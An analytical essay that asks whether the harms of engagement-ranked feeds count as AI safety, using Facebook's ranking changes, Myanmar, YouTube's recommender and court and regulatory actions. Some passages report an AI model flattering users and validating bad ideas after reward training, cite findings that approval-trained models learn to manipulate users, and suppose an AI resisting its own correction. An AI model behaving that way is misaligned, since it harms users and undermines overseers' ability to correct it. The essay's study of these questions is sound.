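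The same standard has to apply to results that critics of social media like. If three months is too short for a null result to reassure us about feeds, one week is too short for a change to establish lasting harm. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the extra warmth lasted. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments on AI persuasion, most of the effect had gone when participants were recontacted, typically ten months later.

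*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists three common misperceptions: that people see a great deal of problematic content on average, that algorithms are largely responsible for what they see, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. The trials support the paper's case against the idea that a ranking algorithm quickly makes its average user hate the other party, but they do not settle whether feeds have changed how newspapers and politicians behave. To answer that, researchers need evidence from changes that affected a whole platform at once, including any records that companies kept of how publishers and parties responded.

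## What records of deployed systems show about correction

Facebook made a change of that kind in January 2018, when it altered how it ranked posts for all its users. Some of its internal records from the following years are public because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed them to the US Congress in 2021. They describe how publishers and political parties reacted to the change, and what managers did after staff told them the ranking was causing harm.

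When an operator does not correct its system, it may be unable to, which means it has lost control in at least one sense, or it may be choosing to use its control for something else. Outsiders can find these cases hard to tell apart. Leaked documents need some care as evidence because Haugen chose what to copy, journalists chose what to quote, and a memo may record only one employee's opinion.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

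Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in January 2018 that he wanted people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching videos. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook overall. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, announced that the system would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

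In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a less publicised motive, based on internal documents they reviewed for the Wall Street Journal. The documents showed that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The new point system gave one point for a like, five for a reshare without text or a reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", and 30 for a significant comment. Multipliers adjusted these points according to whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

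According to CNN, Facebook built the first version of this system in just over a month. A spokeswoman told CNN that significant research had led to MSI and that the company had tested various versions before launch.

The change partly did what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had become worse.

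Publishers and political parties also noticed that Facebook's ranking rewarded divisive posts. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained about this to a Facebook official. One BuzzFeed list about things white people are "guilty of saying" had received 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while the company's articles on animals and self-care reached few people. He wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported similar complaints from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the party's posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

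A trial on individual users would miss this effect. The documents make it credible but do not measure it well. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Hagey and Horwitz also cite research that found insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier under any ranking.

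Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. This answers anyone who blames the 2018 change for all of those divisions, but it does not address the researchers' narrower claim that the change was making posts worse.

Facebook employees proposed several corrections. In April 2019 a data scientist suggested limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who do not follow the original poster. Others later focused on a part of the score that raised a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this part for posts about health and civic affairs limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

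Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change. In an internal memo in April 2020, she wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. In this case the obstacle was a decision by Zuckerberg, who had the most power over the system and knew about the proposal but was unwilling to sacrifice MSI.

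### The "angry" reaction

The history of a single weight makes the delay easier to follow. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, used the leaked documents to trace how many points Facebook gave an "angry" reaction, with a like always worth one:

| Period | Points for an "angry" reaction |
|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 |
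| From September 2020 | 0 |

While the weight was high, a post that angered a few people could outrank one that more people would have liked.

A Facebook employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. By July, staff were circulating a proposal to reduce the weight given to several reactions. At the last minute, Facebook cancelled a plan to apply the reduction worldwide, and an employee later explained that "the voice of caution" had preferred not to treat different emotions differently. The proposal came up again later that year, but the weights stayed the same.

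Facebook kept the harmful weight for more than a year after confirming the problem. When it reduced the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users received less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, yet were as active on the platform as before.

An article in Reason objected that critics had left out the "love" reaction, which had the same extra weight as "angry" and got about 25 times as many clicks (11 billion a week against 429 million). This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Facebook designed its feed around anger. But platform-wide totals don't show how the weight on "angry" affected political posts, where angry reactions were more concentrated. The improvement after Facebook removed that weight suggests that it did some harm.

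Merrill and Oremus also describe a failure in which Facebook was closer to being unable to correct its system. Facebook tried to limit posts it judged harmful by cutting their scores, often in half. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a billion points would still be at the top of anyone's feed after its score was halved. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. No one intended the safeguard to fail, but it failed on some of the posts that the ranking favoured most.

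The cause was ordinary arithmetic, which an engineer could fix by capping the scores, although the result may look like a system overpowering the people in charge of it. Facebook did something similar after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, when it cut the maximum weight for live videos from 600 times the basic value to 60. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how prioritizing engagement might backfire. Ignorance may explain the decisions of early 2018, but it explains much less of what the company did after the reports and tests of 2019.

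### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The forces killed thousands of people, committed widespread sexual violence, burned hundreds of villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Facebook was so dominant in Myanmar that for many people it was effectively the internet, and for years before the campaign the military and Buddhist nationalists had used it to portray the Rohingya as subhuman invaders.

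A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in August 2018 that the role of social media had been "significant" (Opinio Juris, *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*, 2018). Silicon Republic reported at the time that the mission also called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" and asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence. The investigators themselves reported one post to Facebook four times because it attacked a human rights defender and commenters were calling for someone to kill him. Each time, Facebook answered that the post did not break its rules.

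These criticisms are mainly about moderation, meaning how a platform finds and removes posts that break its rules. The mission likewise recommended that social media companies base moderation on international human rights law (reproduced in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*). Chris Sidoti, a member of the mission, later explained that it had no information about how Facebook's ranking algorithms worked. People who cite the UN as having found that the algorithm helped cause the atrocities are therefore claiming more than the mission found.

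Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that Facebook's ranking and recommendation systems actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya and delivered it to the people most likely to act on it. It also argues that better moderation alone could not have solved the problem. Its evidence comes from interviews and from the documents Haugen disclosed.

In 2014 Facebook released stickers with messages such as "Think before you share" for people to place on hateful posts. According to an activist who worked on the campaign, the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post and showed it to more of them. Amnesty also cites internal research from 2016 on large German political groups, which found that 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools. In 2020 a Facebook team studied a video by the anti-Rohingya monk U Wirathu,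 whom Facebook had supposedly banned two years earlier, and found that more than 70% of its views had come from the system automatically playing or suggesting it after other videos.

This evidence shows more about how Facebook's systems generally behaved than about what they did in Myanmar before August 2017. The 2016 research is about Germany, the monk's video is from three years after the atrocities, and the claim about the stickers rests on what activists observed from outside. An aid worker who lived in Myanmar told Amnesty that the vilest comments appeared first, but nobody has compared those feeds with what users would have seen in chronological order. The general who led the military had his own Facebook page and could have reached a large audience without help from ranking. The MSI formula cannot be to blame, since Facebook introduced it five months after the campaign began. Ranking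 by engagement probably made the hatred spread further, but nobody knows by how much.

Amnesty also points to Instant Articles, a programme Facebook introduced in Myanmar in 2016 that paid publishers according to how much engagement their articles received. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar were legitimate news media. That number fell to two by 2017 and zero by 2018. The researcher Victoire Rio, whose work Amnesty cites, found that some of the new sites belonged to people with no political motive who spread rumours about Muslims because it paid well.

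Outsiders warned Facebook long before the killings. Amnesty's timeline begins in November 2012, when Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a Myanmar organisation, raised the issue with a Facebook policy director at a conference. The academic and journalist Aela Callan visited the company's headquarters a year later. In July 2014 a false post accusing two Muslim men of rape set off deadly riots in Mandalay, and the government temporarily blocked Facebook. The company then had one Burmese-speaking moderator for the country, based in Dublin. In 2018, nearly six years after the first warning in the timeline, it hired dozens more and admitted that it had not been doing enough.

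Facebook had enough revenue to employ more moderators who read Burmese in 2014, so hiring so few was a choice. Detecting hate speech automatically was technically difficult, and to some extent still is. An internal document from 2019 estimated that Facebook acted on only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform. The document also said that the company might never have a model that caught most harmful content, but that it could often predict when a ranking change would increase such content. So even if Facebook could not find every hateful post, it could have ranked posts so that viral ones of all kinds spread less. By 2020 it was already making such changes in Myanmar and Ethiopia.

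Moderation has improved since then, but Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* found that Facebook deleted about half of the hate speech it should have acted on, and that the Rohingya were still the main target.

### YouTube's long-horizon recommender

YouTube's engineers have described using reinforcement learning in the live product. If a recommender optimized for long-term results were difficult to correct, YouTube would be a likely place to see it.

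Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google explained one such system in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). It treats a user's recent activity as the state and each recommended video as an action, and it learns to raise the total reward that follows over a period of hours. The main difficulty is that the training records come from older recommenders, which chose videos according to different rules. Chen and colleagues therefore weight each record by

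π(*a* | *s*) / β(*a* | *s*)

where β is the probability that the older system would show video *a* to a user in state *s*, and π is the probability that the new one would. If the older system showed a video 0.5% of the time and the new one would show it 2% of the time, the record counts four times as much. Without this correction, the new system would mostly learn the habits of the old one. The company's own tests found that the method increased viewing on the site by around 1%, which is a great deal of viewing on YouTube.

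Another Google team, led by Eugene Ie, came close to running the comparison between myopic and long-horizon ranking that could reveal tampering. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-Based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a live test on YouTube that compared the existing myopic system with a version that estimated the long-term value of each recommendation. The long-horizon version produced more engagement, confirming on a real platform a benefit that had only been assumed in the simulations. However, the researchers did not measure what users wanted before and after, so the gain could have come from better recommendations, changed tastes or both.

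By then many people regarded YouTube as a case of misaligned AI. In 2020 an article in Quanta Magazine introduced Bostrom's paperclip machine and then called YouTube's recommendations the most alarming present-day example of the same problem. It described a researcher who had watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies and then received recommendations for white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Stories like this attracted attention in early 2018, before research on real viewers weakened them.

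In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting miracle cures or claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators rated sample videos, engineers used the ratings to train a classifier to identify borderline videos, and the recommender gave those videos lower priority. In December 2019, YouTube said it had made more than 30 changes and that Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they had not subscribed to.

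The 70% figure is YouTube's own. The company decided which videos counted as borderline and did not publish the amount of viewing before or after. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid made an independent estimate in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) by repeatedly collecting the recommendations that appeared next to videos from popular news and information channels. They found that conspiracy videos were recommended about 40% less often than at the time of the announcement, after a larger fall and a partial rebound. They collected recommendations without logging in, so their figure leaves out the effect of a person's viewing history.

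Both figures suggest that the correction worked to a considerable extent. YouTube acted about a year after the public criticism began, although Bloomberg reported in 2019 that employees had proposed similar measures earlier and that executives had prioritized growth in viewing. The recommender did nothing to get around the new rules. YouTube made the change without abandoning reinforcement learning or engagement, so the pressure towards other kinds of harmful video remained.

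### OpenAI's sycophantic update

OpenAI corrected a similar problem in a few days. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas and validating their anger or doubts. Three days after the update, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new version had done well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to launch because of the positive signals from users.

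This sequence is much like the one in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, where a model trained on simulated users' approval learned to please them in ways that harmed them. It also shows why a proxy can hide the harm it causes. People liked the flattering model, so a test of whether people liked it gave a good result. OpenAI discounted a warning before the launch that it could have followed. Afterward, it had a previous version ready and a strong reason to restore it, because the flattery was embarrassing and anyone could reproduce it.

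Undoing the update did not end sycophancy in assistants. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, which gives developers a reason to tolerate the problem. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Moore and colleagues of chat records from people who had come to harm while using chatbots. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The analysis covered only people with bad outcomes, so it does not show how often ordinary users come to harm.

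Users who depend on a system can oppose its correction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model in August 2025, some people protested that they had lost a companion, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying customers. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then claimed. The figure depends on OpenAI's own definition of attachment, and some of these people may have been lonely before they used the product. An operator may still meet resistance when it tries to remove a model people are attached to, even though the model does nothing to prevent its removal.

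### What courts and regulators have decided

Legal findings about platform design differ greatly in weight. A complaint in a lawsuit contains allegations, which a verdict or judgment settles unless a higher court reverses it. A regulator's preliminary finding is a provisional view, and the company can respond before any final decision.

The most important verdict so far came from a Los Angeles jury on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, said that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* that jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours. They found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor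 in causing harm. The suit also alleged that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70% of the total. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so the jurors evidently thought the companies had done more than make a mistake. One juror said the jury wanted the companies "to realize this was unacceptable", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta responded that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app, and Google argued that YouTube is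 a streaming service, not a social media site. Both companies said they would appeal.

The verdict is strong evidence of how a jury judged two companies' conduct towards one person, but weaker evidence about recommender systems. The case was about the platforms' overall design, including features such as endless scrolling and notifications, and the jury did not have to decide how much harm came from the learned ranking or whether the ranking had caused a preference shift.

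The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about failing to protect young users from child predators. That verdict provides some evidence about Meta's incentives to keep children safe but very little about optimising engagement, so people should not cite the two verdicts as if they established the same thing.

The sums are small for companies of this size. Meta's share of the California award is $4.2 million, or about 26 minutes of revenue at its 2020 rate of $86 billion a year. The New Mexico award equals about a day and a half of revenue at that rate. But Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) reported that the companies faced thousands of similar claims. If 2,000 of them ended with awards like Kaley's, Meta would owe $8.4 billion, or nearly a tenth of its 2020 revenue. A cost of that size could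 affect which ranking changes a chief executive considers worth launching.

An earlier official finding refers to algorithms more directly. In 2022 a London coroner investigated the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on Instagram and Pinterest. He found that algorithms had sometimes led to binges of such material, including some she had not asked for, and that online content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way. A coroner establishes how someone died and does not decide who is legally liable.

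The European Commission has gone furthest in treating addictive design as a separate issue. In February 2026, after a two-year investigation, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union law that requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission named endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender system, and said that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features affected users' wellbeing. It suggested that TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the finding. If the Commission confirms such a finding in a final decision, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

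Since May 2024, the Commission has also been investigating whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. Opening an investigation shows only that the Commission has suspicions worth pursuing.

The European Commission got a quick result in a related case. TikTok Lite, a version of the app available in France and Spain, gave users points for watching videos and completing other tasks, which they could exchange for rewards. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 because it feared the scheme was addictive, and TikTok suspended the scheme within days. That August, TikTok made a legally binding commitment to withdraw it from the European Union. The scheme was easier to give up than a recommender system would be, because it was new and TikTok could run its main business without it.

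### Could not, or chose not to

The companies in these cases had not lost control in the strict sense, because no system stopped its operator from changing it. When Facebook removed the weight on angry reactions, the feed changed. When YouTube lowered the priority of borderline videos, people watched fewer of them. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic model in about a day.

Facebook had less control over its systems than its managers may have assumed. It did not foresee how political parties would respond to its formula, and for a time it relied on demotions that failed on the highest-scoring posts. It also could not reliably detect hate speech in Burmese. Facebook had trouble at every step of Chin and colleagues' control loop, from sensing a problem to intervening. But many of these technical problems resulted from Facebook's earlier choices, such as launching a formula about a month after starting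 to design it or entering a country without hiring people who could read its language. The longest delays came after employees had identified the problem and proposed a solution.

Weak incentives therefore explain more of the record than technical loss of control does, although "incentives" covers several motives. Zuckerberg was unwilling to reduce engagement. The managers who kept the points for anger seem to have been worried about treating emotions differently, and removing those points did not reduce activity. In Myanmar, the company stood to lose little business by neglecting the people in danger.

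OpenAI may have corrected its system quickly because ordinary users noticed the harm within hours, many of them complained, and going back cost the company almost nothing. At Facebook, much of the harm fell on public debate or on people with no influence over the company, and many users were busy commenting on the posts that caused it. If this explanation is right, correction should be slowest when users enjoy what harms them or when the harm falls on other people. Five cases are too few to establish this, and they are unusual because cases that companies quietly fixed or hid never became public.

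The record also limits how far the term proto-loss-of-control applies. Facebook's ranking between 2019 and 2020 meets the condition that the operator knows about a harm and leaves it uncorrected. The condition that the system must benefit from changing its users is harder to meet. The documents describe publishers and parties who adapted their posts to what worked, sometimes against their own wishes. This change in behaviour raised engagement, but the Spanish parties who said they tried not to attack their opponents had not changed what they wanted. It is also unclear how far the learned ranking found the harmful method itself, because the software learned which posts would provoke comments, but people had decided that a comment should count as 30 likes.

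"Loss of control" is an especially poor description of what happened after April 2020, when Facebook's chief executive considered a wider correction and made it conditional on engagement. He was using his control of the feed. The term fits better when an operator doesn't know what its system is doing, as when Facebook's demotions failed undetected, but the company could correct such failures once somebody noticed them.

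Supporters can reply that control does little for the people being harmed if the company doesn't use it, and that a company which delays a simple ranking change for a year might also delay shutting down a far more dangerous AI. The comparison is reasonable as to the company's motives, but Facebook could wait until September 2020 and still remove the points for anger by changing a number. If an AI were working to prevent its own correction, a delay that long might leave nobody able to correct it.

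## Would a wider scope help AI safety or dilute it?

If a company can correct its feed but chooses not to, AI safety researchers may not be the right people to persuade it. A court or regulator has more power over the company, and the researchers could instead work on systems that might one day resist correction. Supporters of a wider scope have replied partly by asking what "AI safety" should mean, and partly by estimating how much good would come from working on recommendation systems.

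### What the field's name should cover

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, which holds that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size of the harm makes no difference, so a project to make a video feed less harmful to teenagers belongs to the field just as much as one to keep a superintelligence from seizing power.

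The definition still excludes some research, such as work on whether a government may legitimately let an algorithm make a decision, which is about power, and work on using AI to help people flourish, which aims at a benefit. AI safety would cover a change that stopped a feed from keeping people awake, but probably not a feed that encouraged a healthy person to take up running.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice follow the "Catastrophic Conception", under which AI safety deals mainly or only with catastrophic harm from future systems. AI safety in Bostrom's sense is a version of this conception. Another rival definition treats the field as a branch of safety engineering. That would exclude Bostrom's own arguments about intelligence and goals, because they don't use engineering methods.

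To choose between the definitions, Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which best explains why recognised AI safety research belongs together, and which would do most to reduce harm. Most technical research in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to small and large harms alike. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. To answer the second question, they imagine a research community that chooses its projects purely by how much harm each would prevent. A community that considered only catastrophic harm would pass over some of the best projects, and governments that relied on it for advice would hear from fewer experts.

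One reply is that fields often specialise by severity without being arbitrary. Intensive care units, for example, do not treat sprained ankles. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a related worry, that a broader field would give catastrophic risks less attention. They answer that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority. The community will still put this work first if it prevents more harm than other work, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it does not.

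This answer assumes that the community picks the best projects, in which case a longer list to choose from can't make it do worse. But researchers also pick projects that produce quick results or attract funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count it as an advantage that work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess. The same advantage could gradually draw people away from work on superintelligence, even if that work mattered more, because an experiment on a feed can produce results within weeks.

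A specialised field leaves other harms neglected only if nobody else works on them, and researchers on algorithmic fairness and accountability already have their own community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the separation itself does damage, because it lets companies talk about safety while resisting rules on present harms and keeps people with related knowledge apart. They want shared conferences and journals, and no separate "ethics" and "safety" teams in AI companies. They also object to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever it is called.

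They argue more convincingly for cooperation than against specialising. An intensive care unit belongs to a hospital and shares its laboratories, but it keeps its own staff and training. AI safety could likewise include recommender systems while some of its researchers worked only on existential risk. This wider definition would not determine how many people and how much money should go to each.

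### Vendrov and Nixon's estimate

Vendrov and Nixon tried to answer that question in May 2019. Writing for effective altruists, who try to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible, they argued that aligning recommender systems was one of the best causes to work on. They followed a method from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The method scores a problem by its scale, how few people are working on it, and how much of it extra work would solve.

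To estimate scale, Vendrov and Nixon started with the time people spend on platforms. Facebook's users spent about 1 billion hours a day there in 2017, YouTube claimed more than 1 billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million in 2017. Vendrov and Nixon used a rough total of 2.4 billion hours a day, equivalent to 100 million people using the platforms around the clock, or 100 million user-years every year.

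They then guessed that people's wellbeing during this time was 1% lower than it would be with aligned systems. That is a loss of 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a year, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. At that rate, someone who spends an hour a day on a feed loses about 3.7 hours of healthy life a year. The total equals the loss from 20,000 deaths a year among people who each had fifty healthy years left.

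Vendrov and Nixon called the 1% conservative but did not derive it from a study, and said the total could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. That range runs from 10,000 QALYs, equivalent to 200 of those deaths, to 100 million. For the loss to reach 100 million, every hour on a feed would have to lose the entire value of a healthy hour, unless much of the harm fell on the rest of people's lives.

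The trials on live platforms cannot narrow this range much. For someone who uses feeds for an hour a day, a 1% loss of wellbeing during that hour is about 0.04% of the whole day's wellbeing. The trials that found no effect on wellbeing or life satisfaction could not have detected a change that small, whether it was a harm or a benefit.

The yearly loss also differs from the good a researcher could do. Vendrov and Nixon thought aligned recommender systems were inevitable, because companies would invest heavily once someone had shown that they were practical and profitable, so extra research could only bring that moment forward. Their middle estimate was that 10 to 30 people working for three to five years would bring it forward by three years. At 1 million QALYs a year, this would save 3 million QALYs, or 20,000 to 100,000 per person-year. In their best case, a single paper or prototype taking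 one to three person-years would bring it forward by five years. In their worst case, the companies already have all the researchers they can use, and the extra work achieves nothing. They also saw a chance of about 30% that their whole model was wrong in a way that would dramatically undermine the analysis.

### How much would carry over to advanced AI?

In their post, Vendrov and Nixon mainly argue that work on recommender systems would help with the alignment of AGI. They listed technical problems common to both, including how to learn what people value from limited feedback, explain a system's choices, and withstand manipulation. Spies and marketing firms attack large recommender systems constantly, which tests them harder than a company's own staff could. Because these systems have billions of users, researchers can also find out quickly whether an idea works.

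To put a number on this, they borrowed two figures from 80,000 Hours: that AI risk costs the equivalent of 3 billion QALYs a year, and that doubling the effort on it would reduce it by about 1%. They guessed that solving recommender alignment would solve 1% to 10% of AGI alignment. They multiplied this share by the 1% and got a reduction in AI risk of 0.01% to 0.1%. They also said they could imagine the share being as low as 0.1% or as high as 90%. If we multiply each reduction by 3 billion QALYs, the results are:

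| Share of AGI alignment solved | Reduction in AI risk | QALYs a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 300,000 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 3 million |
| 90% | 0.9% | 27 million |

This guess changes the result by a factor of 900. With Vendrov and Nixon's preferred range of 1% to 10%, the spillover is about as large as the direct harm of 1 million QALYs. But they score the spillover three points higher in their table. The scores are logarithmic, and judging by their scores for scale, three points represent a factor of about 30.

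The multiplication by 1% is also questionable, because that figure describes the effect of doubling the effort on AI risk, not of solving part of the alignment problem. If solving recommender alignment solved 1% to 10% of AGI alignment, and misalignment caused all of the risk, the risk would fall by 1% to 10%. That spillover would be worth 30 million to 300 million QALYs a year. Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. They are most useful for showing that the case depends on the spillover, which nobody has measured.

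Research on recommendation systems has probably helped safety research on language models to some extent. Carroll helped study how users' preferences shift in simulated feeds, and later helped show that a language model trained on users' approval can learn to manipulate them. But this is one line of research, and a project that started with language models might have reached the same result sooner.

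Vendrov and Nixon also described ways success could make AI risk worse. If people came to trust friendly, reliable recommender systems, they might hand more decisions to AI, even though the methods behind those systems might fail in more capable ones. Bostrom gave a similar warning about weak systems that behave well. Companies could also use the technology for other aims, such as increasing anger instead of reducing it. Even a well-meant reduction could go wrong if a feed suppressed justified anger, for example about a genocide.

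### Objections and Vendrov's later view

Because Shah thought the evidence of harm was weak, he also doubted that changes would help. In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post, he argued that without a clear problem to fix, nobody could tell whether a given change would do good or harm, so the expected benefit would be low however many people used the system.

In one of his examples, a company trains its feed to show what people say, on reflection, was worth watching. People might not count anything that was merely fun, and then find the feed so dull that they stopped using it. If the company collected too few of these judgements, the system might make terrible mistakes in situations they didn't cover, such as recommending posts that encourage suicide to people who are considering it. And if users could ask for what they wanted in ordinary language, many might ask for evidence that their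 political opponents were awful. These cases are hypothetical, but any reform would have to test for such failures.

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender system said in the same discussion that he did not know what it meant for such a system to be aligned. People surely preferred Netflix's recommendations to random ones, he wrote, but without a way to measure alignment he could not tell whether his team was improving it. Another commenter replied that they had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because the feature made them watch more than they wanted. As a minimal test, they suggested asking whether the user is better off because the system exists.

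A more demanding measure is whether people are still glad, days or weeks later, that they saw something. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith takes this idea from a design sketch by the research organisation Forethought and says he built such a system about twelve years ago.

Vendrov accepted the point about weak evidence but did not think it mattered much to his case. Even if recommender systems were causing no particular problem, he expected some changes, such as letting researchers study the systems from the inside and optimising for what users value on reflection, to be hugely positive. People would benefit directly, and researchers would learn which ways of working with AI lead to good outcomes.

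This defence makes Vendrov's case depend more on the spillover, which Shah expected to be small. Shah added that the skills overlap, so few people would be suited to one kind of work and not the other. Vendrov could reply that researchers working on a feed get real users and quick results, which AGI research lacked in 2019. That advantage has shrunk, because hundreds of millions of people now use language models, and researchers can study alignment directly in those models.

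Vendrov and Shah also disagreed, in effect, about what keeps companies from improving. Vendrov thought missing research was a bigger obstacle than bad incentives. He expected most companies to adopt a reliable measure of value to users even if it meant somewhat less growth in the short term. The record since then is mixed. YouTube's classifier for borderline videos is the kind of tool he had in mind, but a better measure might not have made Facebook remove the extra points for angry reactions any sooner. Another commenter called the problem political, arguing that the algorithms were already doing what their creators wanted.

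### The case for short-term alignment in general

Some effective altruists make a broader case for short-term alignment that does not depend on Vendrov and Nixon's arithmetic. They argue that algorithms influence what people know and pay attention to, which in turn affects public health, charity, animal welfare and science. YouTube's recommender has this influence over about 2 billion people. Measles killed roughly 140,000 people in 2018, although a vaccine exists. If better information could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a feed that promoted sound medical advice might have saved 14,000 lives that year.

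On this view, a recommendation feed could introduce people to effective charities, reward careful reasoning and make concern about long-term risks seem respectable. Work on feeds would also draw people into alignment research. An engineer or politician who dismisses superintelligence as science fiction may still agree that YouTube's algorithm deserves attention, and may learn things that are useful later.

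Critics answer that calling this today's top priority requires comparing it with the alternatives, not just showing a plausible benefit. Health charities already have effective treatments that don't require aligning an algorithm, and advertisements might spread good advice more cheaply than a new kind of feed.

The argument also uses "alignment" in two ways. Vendrov and Nixon used it to mean serving what users would want if they had more time and information. A feed that steers people towards vaccination, less meat and concern about AI instead serves what its designers think is good. When the two differ, the feed is a persuasion tool, however good the cause. A government with different opinions could use the same method, and its officials might sincerely call the result aligned.

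The recruitment argument is more convincing, but it depends on people who start with feeds later moving on to harder problems. A commenter on Vendrov and Nixon's post thought feeds might be harder to align than AGI, because creators adapt to every change in the ranking and the designers have no AGI to help them. If so, people who start with feeds might never finish that work and move on to other problems.

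### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Vendrov and Nixon's critics feared that work on feeds would take effort away from superintelligence. Many others fear the opposite. *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023 that talk of an AI doomsday draws attention away from present risks. An arts and humanities participant interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books like Bostrom's contain wonderful stories that make AGI easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make AGI the greatest risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the editorial by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

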